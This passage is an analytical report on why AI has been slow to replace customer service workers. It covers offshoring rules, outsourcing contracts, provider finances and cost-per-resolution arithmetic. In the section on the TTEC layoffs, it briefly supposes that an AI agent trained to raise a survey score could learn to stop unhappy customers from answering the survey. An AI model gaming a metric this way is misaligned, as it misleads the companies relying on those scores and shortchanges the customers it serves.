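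The proposal hardly mentions AI. This could undermine its purpose, because a company could comply by giving foreign calls to AI instead of hiring Americans. Suppose the phone company gets 1,000 calls a day, and representatives answer 600 abroad and 400 in the United States. To meet a 30% limit, it could move 300 calls to American representatives, or it could give 300 of the foreign calls to an AI agent, leaving 300 of the 1,000 calls abroad. If the FCC excluded AI calls from the total, the company would have to give the AI agent 429 foreign calls, leaving 171 abroad and 400 in the United States.

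A limit on offshore service would also give the company a stronger reason to automate. It would make human help more expensive for some contacts, and a company recovers the cost of connecting an AI agent sooner when the agent replaces expensive representatives. AnswerConnect warned the FCC that most businesses would respond by adopting AI, because the proposal doesn't reward them for using people. AnswerConnect sells human service and would benefit from such a reward, but its reasoning is consistent with these costs.

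Another FCC idea would work in the opposite direction. Internet providers would have to state on a standard label what percentage of their customer service calls American representatives handle. If calls handled by AI counted in the total, a provider could raise its percentage by hiring Americans but not by automating its foreign calls.

Some companies may bring jobs back rather than automate them. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, points to Charter, a cable company that announced it would move an acquired company's call centre jobs to the United States. But the FCC reviews many such acquisitions, so Charter may also have wanted the regulator's goodwill. Companies are most likely to hire Americans for the calls that AI still handles badly, such as complicated disputes. As voice systems improve, the same limit on offshoring would increasingly lead companies to automate.

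The FCC may not have the power to impose these rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the main law the FCC relies on covers practices similar to price-gouging and doesn't let the agency reorganise call centres. A group representing internet phone companies told the FCC that rigid rules could lead to shorter opening hours and longer waits. Some customers might then choose AI only because it answered first.

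### How much of the lag law can explain

Much of the delay happened before these rules existed. Companies had already been slow to replace representatives for three years when Spain's law came into force, and most companies it covers had until the end of June 2026 to comply. The two federal proposals in the United States are not yet law. American companies could automate far more of their customer service without violating either one, but only about a fifth of the managers in Gartner's 2026 survey said they had cut staff because of AI.

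Neither liability nor regulation was among the main obstacles that managers named in the surveys of Philippine providers and of companies that use AI in customer service. Fear of liability could be part of other answers, such as weak demand from clients, but most managers don't seem to have it in mind.

Law has more influence on particular decisions. The union's tribunal case against the Commonwealth Bank of Australia suggests that employment law can delay job cuts even where customers have no right to speak to a person. Liability is probably also one reason companies let AI agents answer questions long before they let them approve large refunds. But companies would limit that authority anyway, because they would lose money on mistaken refunds even if nobody sued.

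Spain is the best place to measure the effect of a right to reach a person. Researchers could compare retailers just above the law's size limits with those just below them, before and after June 2026. They would need each retailer's total number of contacts, the number its AI agent resolved, and the hours its representatives worked. If the law slows automation, the share of contacts that AI resolves should grow more slowly at the larger retailers than at the smaller ones. The smaller retailers must still offer personal attention under an older, weaker rule, so this comparison would measure only the effect of the stricter rules. Researchers could also compare Spain with Portugal at a retailer that uses the same AI agent in both countries.

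The best evidence on liability would come from comparing different kinds of questions within a single company. Suppose an airline's AI agent is equally accurate about baggage allowances and refund rights, and representatives spend the same time on both kinds of question. If the airline lets the AI answer baggage questions but sends refund questions to a person, the cost of a mistake is probably the reason. If it automates both equally, liability isn't holding it back.

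If the FCC adopts its limit on calls answered abroad, researchers could track where the calls that leave Manila go. They could compare phone companies, which would have to comply, with retailers, which wouldn't, although both often use the same providers. If phone companies' foreign calls went mostly to AI agents while retailers' calls stayed abroad, the rule would have sped up the automation of work it was meant to return to the United States.

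## How outsourcing contracts reward or discourage automation

A provider that bills by the hour loses revenue when AI does some of its work, so it has little reason to automate unless it fears losing the client. If the client pays for results instead, that incentive can reverse, but the two then have to agree on what counts as a solved problem. Contracts probably delay automation only by months or a few years, because they expire and clients can sometimes automate without the provider. When a client takes work away, the provider's staff can lose their income within weeks.

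### Common contract terms

Under most outsourcing contracts, the client pays for people's time, either for each hour a representative works or through a monthly fee for each staffed workstation, called a seat. A Philippine representative typically costs the client $12 to $16 an hour, according to figures Ammachchi takes from PITON-Global, an outsourcing advisory firm. The client forecasts how many contacts it will get, and the provider hires and schedules enough people to answer them.

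Contracts often run for several years, and some set a minimum volume. The phone company might have to pay for at least 85% of the hours it forecast, even if it sends the provider less work. This protects the provider, which has to rent offices and train people before it earns anything. But if AI removes more than 15% of the forecast work, the phone company saves nothing from the reduction beyond 15% until the contract ends.

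Service targets can also penalise automation. Suppose the provider must keep the average contact under eight minutes or lose 5% of its monthly fee. When an AI agent takes over the simple contacts, those left for representatives take longer on average (10.6 minutes in the earlier example). The provider would miss the target and lose the 5%, even though its representatives are no slower than before.

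The provider usually also agrees to an indemnity, a promise to cover losses that its mistakes cause the client. An AI agent can repeat the same mistake with every customer, so the provider will want the client to share the risk before it lets AI answer customers.

Rules on customer data can stop an automation project. The contract may let the provider use recordings and account details only to serve the phone company. The provider then needs permission to send conversations to an AI developer's model, and it can't use one client's recordings to train an AI agent for another. A large provider may therefore have millions of useful examples that it isn't allowed to combine.

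### What automation does to a provider's profit

Suppose the provider supplies 1,000 seats for 160 hours each a month, charges $12 an hour and pays its workers $9. It then introduces AI that cuts those hours by 30% and costs $0.2 million a month. The table compares hourly billing with outcome pricing, in which the client pays for each resolved contact. It assumes the number of resolved contacts and the price per contact stay the same, and it excludes offices and other overheads.

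| Monthly figures | Before AI | Hourly billing with AI | Outcome pricing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.92 million | $1.34 million | $1.92 million |
| Wages | $1.44 million | $1.01 million | $1.01 million |
| Margin before AI cost | $0.48 million | $0.34 million | $0.91 million |
| Margin after AI cost | $0.48 million | $0.14 million | $0.71 million |

Under hourly billing, using AI cuts the provider's margin by 30% even if somebody else pays for the AI, and by 72% if the provider pays. Under outcome pricing, using AI raises its margin by almost half.

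The two companies' combined gain from the AI is the same under either contract. The AI saves $0.43 million a month in wages and costs $0.2 million, for a net gain of $0.23 million. Under hourly billing, the client gains $0.58 million and the provider loses $0.34 million. They could make up the provider's loss without outcome pricing by raising the hourly rate to $15.07, which would restore the provider's old margin and leave the whole net gain to the client. But a manager at the phone company would have to defend a 26% higher rate and trust the provider to reduce the hours as promised.

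Under outcome pricing, low wages weaken the provider's incentive to automate. If the provider paid $5 an hour, automating 30% of the work would save $0.24 million in wages, only $0.04 million more than the AI costs. Below about $4.17 an hour, the provider would lose money on the AI. Switching to outcome pricing would therefore speed up automation more in Ohio than in Manila, where wages are lower.

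The provider's gain from outcome pricing may also be temporary. When the contract is up for renewal, a competitor with similar AI can offer a lower price. If competition pushed the provider's margin back to its original 25% of revenue, it would earn $0.40 million a month, less than it earned before automating. It may still have to automate to keep the client.

### Why clients don't simply automate without the provider

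The phone company could buy the AI agent directly for $0.2 million a month and pay the provider only for the remaining hours. Its total bill would fall from $1.92 million to $1.54 million. This saving of $0.38 million is larger than the two companies' combined gain of $0.23 million because the phone company would also stop paying the provider's margin on the automated hours.

A minimum volume can remove most of that saving. If the phone company has to pay for 85% of the original hours, it saves only $0.09 million a month. If the minimum is 90%, buying the AI agent costs it slightly more than doing nothing. But the minimum ends with the contract. If companies sign three-year contracts at different times, a third of the contracts expire each year and the average one has 18 months left. Contract terms could have delayed some projects since 2024, but they can't explain a lag of ten years.

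The phone company may also depend on the provider's knowledge. The provider's supervisors know which rules representatives actually follow and which problems return every month, while the phone company may have no staff who have answered a customer in years. The phone company would have to connect the AI agent to its systems and supervise it, work that many companies outsourced customer service to avoid. It would still need the provider for escalations, and the provider might ask for a higher rate to handle only difficult contacts.

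Hourly contracts are unlikely to be the main reason customer service as a whole has been slow to automate, although they may matter a good deal at particular providers. If they were the main reason, centres that companies run for themselves should have automated much faster than outsourced ones, because no outside provider would lose revenue. Salesforce, which ran its own support, made unusually large cuts, but only 21% of the managers in Gartner's 2026 survey had cut staff because of AI, and many of them presumably run their own centres.

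### Paying for results

PITON-Global expects outcome pricing to replace hourly billing. Its best example is an online retailer with 1.2 million contacts a month. Ammachchi reports that after the retailer switched to outcome pricing in stages, its cost per resolved contact fell from $4.80 to $1.20 within six months, while the provider's investment in AI rose by 340%.

This deal was very good for the retailer but may have been terrible for the provider. If the provider received the full price and resolved every contact, its monthly revenue fell from $5.76 million to $1.44 million. A provider with a 25% margin would have earned $1.44 million in profit before the change, and could earn that much afterwards only if it had no costs. On these figures, providers who resist outcome pricing would be protecting their margins, although Ralf Ellspermann of PITON-Global says they "are not protecting their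 margins". A provider might accept such a price to keep a client or win a larger one.

It is hard to tell how many contracts have changed. TP, formerly Teleperformance, reports in its *2026 first half results* (2026) that outcome-based work and back-office services together make up over 15% of its revenue and are growing by a mid-single-digit percentage. Outcome-based work alone has a smaller share, and TP defines it as sales, debt collection and persuading customers not to leave. Companies paid commissions for such results long before language models, and the figure is weak evidence about payment for resolved complaints or billing questions.

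A sale is easier to count than a resolution. The provider might count a contact as resolved when the chat ends without an escalation, while the client might want to wait a week to see whether the customer comes back. At Taobao's 43% rate of repeat contacts, 100 chats at $4 per resolution would bring the provider $400 under its own definition and $228 under the client's. To earn $400 under the client's definition, the provider would have to charge about $7 per resolution.

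The two companies also have to decide who gets paid when several people or systems work on the same problem. If an AI agent identifies the roaming charge, a representative explains it and the phone company's specialist cancels it, the provider has done much of the work without completing the resolution. A provider paid only for completed resolutions would try to avoid such cases. It might also make it hard for customers to report that a problem has returned. The client can guard against both problems by checking a random sample of contacts and paying more for difficult ones, but these measures bring back some of the administration that outcome pricing was supposed to remove.

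Outcome pricing may be one reason revenue has grown faster than employment in the Philippines, as Ammachchi suggests. But this is possible only if providers keep part of the savings. If they pass on as much as the online retailer's provider seems to have done, revenue could fall faster than employment.

### Results at TP, Concentrix and TaskUs

TP's revenue in the first half of 2026 was €4.88 billion, down 1.7% after adjusting for exchange rates and changes in the group. Revenue from customer care, its largest line of business, still grew by a low single-digit percentage, even though clients were moving more work offshore, where each hour costs them less. The amount of care work TP handles may therefore be growing faster than its revenue from that work, which would fit the view that cheap labour and rising demand keep people employed.

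TP lost the most revenue in Trust & Safety, which is mainly content moderation for online platforms. Excluding this business, TP's revenue grew by 1.7%. If Trust & Safety made up a tenth of revenue a year earlier, it shrank by about a third. TP attributes the decline in the Americas to faster automation, which reduced the volume of work, and to stronger competition.

Content moderation shows that outsourcing doesn't necessarily protect jobs from automation. The platforms own the systems moderators use, so they can send less material to people without asking TP to change anything. An AI system can also remove a post without having to talk to an upset customer or correct a bill. Customer care could be automated too once AI agents can finish more of the work and clients have connected the agents to their systems.

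TP has more than doubled its AI projects in a year, to about 1,400 at the end of September, and over 35% of its clients use at least one of its AI products, according to ABC Bourse's *TP (Ex Teleperformance)* (2026). These figures don't show how much work the products do, because a client that uses an assistant in one small team counts as much as one that has automated half of its contacts. Customer care grew slightly faster in the third quarter than in the second, according to ABC Bourse's *TP ajuste son objectif de chiffre d’affaires 2026* (2026). But TP now expects its total revenue to fall by 1.5% to 2.5% in 2026, after earlier forecasting growth of up to 2%.

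TP aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year, or about 1.6% of its revenue. The target was at least €100 million in its *2025 annual results*, before TP expanded the programme in July. Much of the saving may come from managers and offices, because the expansion includes cuts to administration and overheads. The target is therefore a poor measure of how many representatives AI will replace. TP expects to record half of the savings in 2026, along with restructuring costs of €120 million to €140 million.

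StockStory's *CNXC Q3 Deep Dive* (2026) reports that Concentrix's revenue also fell, by 1.2% to $2.45 billion, in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, and that the company forecast less revenue for the next quarter than analysts had expected. Concentrix had an operating loss of about $0.9 billion, or 37.1% of revenue. Its adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation were $363 million, so the loss probably reflects a large write-down rather than a sudden collapse in customer service work.

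Both companies are still opening offices in the Philippines. Concentrix has announced a site in Quezon City that should create 4,000 jobs, equal to less than 1% of its worldwide staff in November 2025. In October 2026 TP opened its 29th Philippine site, with more than 1,000 jobs (Macayan, *TP opens 29th Philippine site in Pasay, adding 1,000+ jobs*, 2026). These announcements are good evidence that the companies expect to need people there for some time. But they leave out any jobs lost elsewhere, so they can't show whether total employment is rising.

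The chief executive of TaskUs, a smaller provider, has made the boldest claim about costs, estimating that AI agents could make customer support 25% to 50% cheaper, according to Revelio Labs. This implies a drastic change in how a provider works. If the provider in the worked example cut its bill by 25%, the client would save $0.48 million a month, which equals the provider's entire margin. To earn the same profit, the provider would have to cut its own costs by a third, or by two-thirds if it cut the bill by 50%.

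### What happens to representatives when a client leaves

Providers hire many representatives for a particular client's account. When the client ends the contract or sends less work, the provider has to find those representatives another account, pay them to wait or stop paying them. In the Philippines, the provider can suspend them on "floating status". The labour lawyer Arnold de Vera told Rappler that no law formally sets out floating status, but that the Supreme Court has accepted it as a temporary stoppage when a company has too little work for its staff.

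For workers, the suspension can mean months without income. Rappler describes a provider that gave floating status to staff working on an Australian client's account. The process lasted 90 days, including 30 for redeployment, and the company paid them nothing during that time. Workers may also have to interview for a new account. In a case before the Supreme Court of the Philippines, the provider Telus said it had scheduled interviews for a worker's transfer to another account. He hadn't attended them and had already filed a dismissal complaint.

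A dispute at TTEC, an American provider, shows how hard it can be to establish why people lost their work. The BPO Industry Employees Network (BIEN), a workers' association, says that job cuts and other measures affected at least 1,500 people who served the American phone company Verizon from three Philippine sites. That would be about one in fifteen of TTEC's more than 23,000 employees in the Philippines. BIEN bases its account on more than 200 testimonies, Castor reports in *‘MASS JOB CUTS’*. Some workers said TTEC had put them on floating status with no return date, and others said it had pressed them to resign.

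Former employees alleged that they lost their jobs because Verizon had ended its contract, according to Ammachchi, but other accounts give a different cause. *BPO company's layoffs, rights violations should be probed* (2026), a statement by the Philippine labour rights group CTUHR, says that TTEC acted after Verizon discovered that TTEC had manipulated customer surveys and other measures to earn higher rankings and incentives. In Judilla's *BPO Workers File Illegal Dismissal Complaint Against Company in Iloilo*, the workers said that TTEC suspended many of them for 30 days for booking too many store appointments for callers, and then dismissed them. They said that managers had encouraged or tolerated the practice because it made customers less likely to complete a survey that might lower the ratings.

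TTEC explained the layoffs in much more general terms. It told Castor, in *TTEC calls Philippine layoffs ‘need-based’ as workers push back*, that it adjusts staffing as clients' needs and market conditions change, follows the law, and offers affected employees other roles "whenever possible". More than 60 workers in Iloilo have filed a complaint for illegal dismissal. Both accounts could be partly true, since Verizon might have reduced its orders while TTEC dismissed some people over the surveys.

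The alleged manipulation also illustrates a risk of outcome pricing. If providers or their managers can earn more by keeping unhappy customers from answering a survey, some may do so. An AI agent trained to raise the same survey score could learn a similar trick and use it in every conversation.

Neither TTEC nor the workers blame AI for the cuts. Verizon was reducing costs generally. In November 2025 it began cutting more than 13,000 of its own jobs and was also spending much less on outsourced labour, according to Human Resources Online's *Verizon begins reducing workforce by more than 13,000 employees*. The link between a lost contract and lost jobs is clearer at Alorica, another provider. According to Nearshore Americas' *Alorica Cuts 440 Jobs in Uruguay After Verizon Ends Contract*, Alorica dismissed about 440 people in Uruguay after Verizon ended a contract there. Only 265 of them worked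 directly for Verizon. They learned on 14 August that their jobs would end on 30 August.

TTEC's explanation would be accurate whether a client had moved the work to a cheaper country, lost customers or given the work to an AI agent. The client decides whether to use AI, and the provider sees a smaller order but may not know the reason. Surveys that ask providers about AI will therefore miss some of the jobs that AI replaces.

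Unpaid suspension also makes it cheaper for a provider to automate. In the worked example, AI takes over the work of 300 representatives. Paying them while they wait for another account would cost $0.43 million a month, the same amount in wages that automation was supposed to save. Philippine unions want a law, the Magna Carta for BPO Workers, to close what they call the floating status loophole. If the law required providers to pay workers while they waited, providers would have a reason to automate only as fast as workers quit or could be moved to other work.

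## The price of a resolved request and the demand for service

At current prices, an AI agent that resolves most of the requests it gets costs much less than an American representative, but it may save little or nothing compared with one in the Philippines or India. Low wages can explain part of the delay offshore, but not why Americans still answer so many chats. The idea that cheaper service creates more work for people has less support, because the available figures don't show contacts growing fast enough.

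### When an AI agent saves money

To decide whether an AI agent should try a request before a representative does, the phone company needs five numbers:

- h, the cost of having a representative handle the contact
- a, the cost of each attempt by the AI agent
- p, the share of attempts that end in a resolution
- r, the extra cost of repair after a failure, such as the time a representative spends reading what has already happened
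- l, the expected cost of liability per contact, beyond what human mistakes would have cost

Without AI, each contact costs h. With AI, the company pays a + l for every contact, and for the share that fails (1 − p) it also pays h + r. It saves money if

a + l + (1 − p)(h + r) < h

Subtracting (1 − p)h from both sides gives a simpler condition:

a + l + (1 − p)r < ph

The left side is what the company pays to use the AI agent, and the right side is the labour cost the agent saves. Suppose an attempt costs $1, 60% of attempts succeed, each failure adds $0.50 and there is no extra liability. The left side is then $1.20 per contact. If a representative costs $2 per contact, the agent saves $1.20 of labour and the company breaks even. If a representative costs $8, the agent saves $4.80 of labour, or $3.60 after costs. A company with centres at both costs should therefore automate the expensive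 one first. Failures there probably cost more to repair too, but even if each added $2, the company would save $3.00 per contact.

This order can reverse if the offshore centre gets much easier requests. If the AI agent resolved 90% of contacts at the $2 centre and only 20% at the $8 centre, it would save $0.75 per contact offshore and $0.20 at home. eSkill reports that AI is causing the steepest job cuts in countries such as India and the Philippines because companies send their simplest calls there, but gives no figures.

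A manager can also overestimate the saving by using the average cost of a contact for h. In the earlier staffing example, an average contact took 7.2 minutes and a simple one took four. At $1 a minute, an AI agent that resolved 60% of the simple contacts would save $1.20 per simple contact. A manager who used the average would expect to save $3.12.

### What people and AI agents charge

An incoming call costs an American contact centre $7.20 on average, according to ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide*, which surveyed 207 organisations. Its comparisons with other channels imply that a web chat costs about $5.85 and an email about $4.90. The 2024 edition put the cost of a call at $6.91, so human service is slowly becoming more expensive.

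Philippine costs per contact are harder to find, but hourly prices give a rough estimate. At $14 an hour, the middle of the range that clients typically pay, a representative who spends 48 minutes of each hour on eight-minute calls costs $2.33 per call. One who handles three eight-minute chats at a time costs about $0.78 per chat.

AI suppliers publish their prices, though large clients may negotiate lower ones. HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer service software, charges $0.50 per resolved conversation. Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent* lists $0.99 per outcome, and AWS Marketplace's *Zendesk Add-Ons* lists $1.50 per resolution for Zendesk, which also sells customer service software. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists options including $2 per conversation and, for one product, $2 per resolution.

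If the client pays only for success, each attempt costs it p times the fee on average. HubSpot says its AI agent resolves 65% of conversations, and Salesforce says its agent resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. The table applies the 65% rate to every supplier and assumes a repair cost of $0.50 and no extra liability. The last column shows how much a representative has to cost per contact before the AI agent saves money.

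| Supplier | Price | Break-even cost of a representative |
|---|---|---|
| HubSpot | $0.50 per resolution | $0.77 |
| Fin | $0.99 per outcome | $1.26 |
| Zendesk | $1.50 per resolution | $1.77 |
| Salesforce | $2 per resolution | $2.27 |
| Salesforce | $2 per conversation | $3.35 |

All of these are well below the cost of an American chat. Against a Philippine chat at $0.78, only HubSpot's AI agent breaks even, by one cent. The comparison is more favourable for phone calls, but voice can be priced separately, and Fin negotiates its voice prices with each client. In a Salesforce example, an AI agent changes reservations by phone, and 300 calls cost $180, or $0.60 each.

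A client also has to check what it is paying for. Fin counts a conversation as resolved if the customer asks for no more help after the last answer, which can include a customer who has given up. If a fifth of the customers whose conversations were counted as resolved later came back with the same problem, each real resolution would cost $1.24 instead of $0.99. Fin also charges when its software completes a procedure that the client has set up to end with a handover to a person. In the roaming dispute, the phone company might pay $0.99 for an identity check and a summary, and then pay the specialist.

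Salesforce's price for a request depends heavily on whether the client pays per conversation or per action. Salesforce (2025) introduced a price of $0.10 per action alongside its $2 per conversation. Checking the status of an order takes two actions, so it costs $0.20 when the client pays per action, a tenth of the price per conversation.

At these prices, cost probably isn't the main reason people still handle most American web chats. With HubSpot's price and 65% resolution rate, a company would save about $3.30 on a $5.85 chat. Yet ContactBabel found that American centres handled only 18% of web chats without a person, up from 6% in 2020. Companies that buy an AI agent may get easier questions than other companies, and the fee doesn't cover connecting and supervising the software. But the gap between 18% and 65% is large enough to suggest that other obstacles matter more in the United States.

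In India, the costs of human and AI service are much closer. Ravindran and colleagues collected prices from industry guides and found that a representative there costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute, including overheads, while a managed voice AI service costs 4 to 9. At the midpoints of these ranges, a representative costs about twice as much as AI. The paper says four to five times as much, but this is true only if the most expensive representatives are compared with the cheapest AI. At the midpoint prices, an eight-minute call costs about $1.32 with a representative and $0.61 with AI. If the AI agent resolves 60% of calls, and each failed call goes to a representative and adds another $0.50, the company loses about two cents per call by using AI, even though AI costs about half as much per minute.

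### Gartner's three-dollar forecast

Gartner (2026) predicted in January that generative AI would cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, more than many offshore representatives cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, AI suppliers to stop subsidising their prices, and companies to use AI for more complex requests. Patrick Quinlan, a Gartner analyst, said in Fisher's *AI's Broken Promise* (2026) that, by some estimates, suppliers of language models subsidise their prices by up to 90%. He added that newer models can use three to ten times as many tokens, the pieces of text that suppliers bill for, in a similar conversation.

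How much these changes matter depends on how quickly the cost of a given level of ability falls. Suppose an AI agent costs $1 per resolution, of which 10 cents pays for the language model. If that 10 cents covers only a tenth of the model's real cost, ending the subsidy raises the total to $1.90. If the supplier also switches to a model that uses three times as many tokens, the total reaches $3.90. But if the cost of the same ability halves every year, the model's cost falls from $3 to 19 cents in four years, bringing the total down to $1.09.

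Quinlan accepts that tokens have become cheaper for older models. That drop may be what matters in customer service, since a company doesn't need the newest model for requests that an older one already resolves. Small models also did well in the tests on support requests and complaints.

The suppliers' own prices give mixed evidence. In April 2026, HubSpot switched from charging $1.00 per conversation, or about $1.54 per resolution at its 65% resolution rate, to $0.50 per resolution, a cut of about two-thirds. However, HubSpot may be accepting low profits to win clients, which is the kind of pricing Gartner expects to end. Fin still charges its 2023 launch price of 99 cents per resolution, according to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, although much better models have come out since. Salesforce (2026) completed its purchase of Fin in September,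 so it now sells resolutions for both $0.99 and $2. These prices probably depend as much on what clients will pay as on what the software costs to run.

Gartner's argument is stronger on the costs outside the model. Clark, in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?*, lists software that coordinates the AI's steps, controls on what it may do, and systems that find the right documents. Companies also need specialists, who earn more than representatives. Two specialists at $150,000 each add $3 to the cost of each resolution at a company with 100,000 resolutions a year, but only 15 cents at one with two million. Gartner's figure may therefore already be too low for some small companies, though it seems too high for routine requests at large ones.

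The forecast also matters less for American jobs than it may appear to. If a resolution cost $3 and the AI agent resolved 60% of calls, a company would still save $2.32 on a $7.20 American call, but it would lose $0.60 on a $2.33 Philippine one. The forecast could therefore be consistent with an earlier Gartner prediction, cited by Ravindran and colleagues, that AI agents would cut operating costs by about 30% by 2029, if the savings come mainly from countries with high wages. Call Centre Helper's *Gartner GenAI Cost Forecast Sparks Industry Pushback* considers the new forecast inconsistent with many of Gartner's earlier ones.

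### How much demand would have to grow

Even where AI saves money, companies could go on employing as many people if they handled many more contacts. The amount of human work is proportional to

(1 − s)Q / m

where s is the share of contacts that AI resolves alone, Q is the total number of contacts and m is the number each representative can handle in a given time. Suppose AI agents take over 20% of contacts, and AI assistants help the remaining representatives handle 15% more. The same number of contacts then requires only 0.8/1.15, or about 70%, of the original staff. To keep headcount level, contacts would have to rise by 44%.

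The real threshold is probably lower because AI agents tend to take the easy contacts. At the ratio in the earlier staffing example, resolving 20% of contacts would save only about 11% of the work, and contacts would have to rise by 29%.

Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (2024) projected a much smaller increase of 16% between 2024 and 2028, caused mainly by people buying more online. With that increase, the centre in the first example would need 19% fewer people, or about 10% fewer if the AI agents took mostly easy contacts.

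Laws could change this by reducing s. Gartner expects that rules guaranteeing access to a person will raise the number of contacts that human agents handle by 30% by 2028. That increase would more than offset the 19% fall. But many more countries would probably have to pass laws like Spain's, and many customers would have to insist on using them.

### Whether cheaper service has created more contacts

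Rogelberg quotes Slok as saying of call centre work that "companies are buying more of it, not less." The evidence is that employment in the Philippine industry rose every year from 2016 to 2025. Much of that growth came before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused it. Rising employment in one country also doesn't show that companies are handling more contacts overall. Slok returned to the subject in August with national unemployment rates, which don't show this either.

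Apollo (2026), from Slok's own firm, uses customer service as an example of the opposite effect. It argues that lower costs expand some markets, such as wealth management, and shrink others. If AI makes support requests cheaper to resolve and their number stays fixed, the industry contracts. Slok expects the number to grow, but neither he nor Apollo (2026) provides data to settle the question.

Factory owners wanted more power, so they bought more when coal power became cheaper. But most people don't want to contact their phone company more often, and cheaper service doesn't cause more billing errors.

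But companies do ration service, so there is some unmet demand. American callers wait 74 seconds on average, a third longer than before the pandemic, and a quarter have already tried and failed to solve their problem online, according to ContactBabel. If companies answered faster or stopped hiding their phone numbers, more people would probably call. Some companies might also spend their savings on better service. Lyft, the ride-hailing company, says in eSkill's article that an AI system saved it millions of dollars, which it put into training representatives. They now spend more time on complicated disputes and on a service that gives older riders a direct phone line. This is a small example of what Slok describes, although Lyft hasn't shown that it employs more people as a result.

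Older self-service technology gives better evidence that cheap service can create more work for people. *Does the Web Reduce Customer Service Cost?* (Kumar and Telang, 2012) studied a large American health insurer that let customers look up their policies and claims online. Use of the website increased phone calls by 14%, according to Call Centre Helper's *Does Self-Service Really Reduce Call Volumes?*. The new information left some customers uncertain, so they called to ask about it.

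*Voice AI in the Contact Centre* reports that 21% of self-service sessions on the web lead to a phone call. Whether a website reduces calls depends on how many of its users would otherwise have called. With 1,000 users, the website cuts calls from 700 to 210 if 700 of them would have called, but raises calls from 100 to 210 if only 100 would have. AI agents may create fewer extra calls than the insurer's website did, because they can answer follow-up questions and fix some problems themselves. A 14% rise is also well below both 29% and 44%.

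Worldwide headcount has fallen since 2023, so demand hasn't grown enough to prevent a decline, though it could still have grown considerably. If the remaining representatives, 5.3% fewer than before, each handled 15% more contacts, they would handle 9% more in total. eSkill cites a Los Angeles Times report of layoffs at contact centres that serve Microsoft, Uber and Hyatt, and says centres can now handle more inquiries with fewer people. Such growth would support Slok's point about volume but not the conclusion about jobs.

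Offshoring explains part of the contrast between the Philippines and the United States, but probably not all of it. The United States lost about 148,000 customer service representative jobs in the same year that Philippine contact centres added 60,000. Even if every new Philippine job had moved from the United States, those jobs would account for only about 40% of the American loss. Some work may also have gone to India or Latin America.

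### AI that makes offshoring easier

Emma Harrington's argument is about the cost of trading across a language barrier. Suppose an American call costs $7.20 and a Philippine one $2.33. Moving the call saves a phone company $4.87, so the company gains unless misunderstandings cost it more than that, for example because customers call back or cancel. If software halves the cost of misunderstandings, companies that would have lost between $4.87 and $9.74 per call to them now gain from moving too.

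The eBay study that Harrington cites shows that better translation can increase trade, but it covered written listings for goods. A customer with a billing dispute needs much more than a readable description. The effect may also be smaller for Philippine representatives, most of whom already speak good English.

Most evidence on call centres comes from people who sell the software. Sharath Narayana of Sanas says its accent software has "helped create thousands of new jobs in India", but doesn't say how many of those jobs would otherwise have gone to the Philippines. Such software could weaken the Philippines' advantage over India, and live translation could weaken the Philippines' position further by letting companies hire in poor countries where few people speak English.

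AI can also help offshore workers do the job itself. HCAMag reports that some complex work is moving to offshore centres because AI tools let less experienced staff do it competently. This is plausible, since the assistant in the American field study helped beginners most. A client might then have workers in the Philippines handle disputes that it used to keep for specialists at home.

Moving work offshore makes automating it less worthwhile. With an AI agent that costs $1 per attempt and resolves 60% of requests, the phone company would save $3.12 on each call handled in the United States but only $0.20 on each call handled in Manila. If connecting the agent costs $500,000, the company would recover that money after about 160,000 American calls or 2.5 million Philippine ones. Software that helps people work across borders could therefore delay their replacement by AI. But the delay could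 be short. If the price of an attempt fell to $0.50, the saving on a Philippine call would rise to $0.70, and the company would recover its money after about 720,000 calls.

### Cavell's forecast of continued growth

The analyst firm Cavell expects demand for representatives to grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million by 2029. *Global Displacement of 1.9m Contact Centre Agents by Automation by 2029*, which announces the forecast, says automation and AI assistance will replace 1.9 million people. *Bombshell Study Finds That Global Contact Center Agent Roles Will Increase* (Fisher, 2025) instead describes the 1.9 million as new jobs that AI will prevent. In Fisher's reading, demand would have reached 18.7 million without AI, so AI would prevent more than half of the growth that would otherwise occur.

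Cavell assumes a fairly small effect from AI. Its figures imply that AI will reduce the number of people needed in four years by about 10% (16.8 million instead of 18.7 million). If AI assistants made every representative 15% more productive, the reduction would be 13%, even if AI agents resolved nothing on their own. Adding the 20% automation from the earlier example would reduce the number of people needed to about 13 million, even with the growth in demand that Cavell projects.

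Cavell's mid-2025 forecast already looks optimistic. It implies growth of 2.4% a year, while the worldwide headcount tracked by Revelio Labs has been falling by about 2.2% a year. Cavell is forecasting demand, which can be high while employment falls if centres can't fill their vacancies, and many centres were short of staff. But a shortage of workers wouldn't easily explain why American employers cut so many of these jobs in 2025.

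Forrester, another research firm, expects AI to eliminate half of customer service jobs by 2030, according to eSkill. If contacts rise by 16% and representatives become 15% more productive, AI agents would have to take over about half of the work for that many jobs to disappear. With the same productivity gain, Cavell's forecast implies that AI agents would handle almost no work on their own. The two firms therefore disagree much more about how much work AI agents will take over than about how quickly demand will grow.

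### Volumes and prices to collect

Testing Slok's argument requires counts of contacts as well as workers. *US Contact Centers* (2025), an industry report, has figures for incoming contacts by channel, including self-service, since 2007. These could show whether total American demand for service has grown faster since companies began using language models. The analysis would have to account for changes in online sales and the number of customers, since a shop that doubles its orders will get more questions regardless of what support costs.

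The provider records described earlier could show where people answer customer contacts, which national totals can't. Researchers would also need the full price per resolution, including the cost of specialists, repairs and connecting the software. If contacts per customer stayed the same while hours worked fell in Ohio and rose in Manila, the work moved. If contacts per customer rose, and hours rose in Manila without falling in Ohio, demand grew.

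HubSpot's price cut is a good opportunity to measure how demand responds to cheaper service. More than 8,000 of its clients had activated its AI agent when the price changed on 14 April 2026. HubSpot could compare the number of conversations per customer and the hours worked by its clients' representatives before and after that date. The clients that had paid most per resolution got the largest cut, so if price was the cause, demand should have grown most among them. If their total conversations hardly changed and AI handled more of them, the lower price led clients to substitute AI for representatives. If conversations rose sharply and the clients also needed more hours from representatives, that would be the evidence Slok's explanation currently lacks.

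## What the lag implies for takeoff speed and economic forecasts

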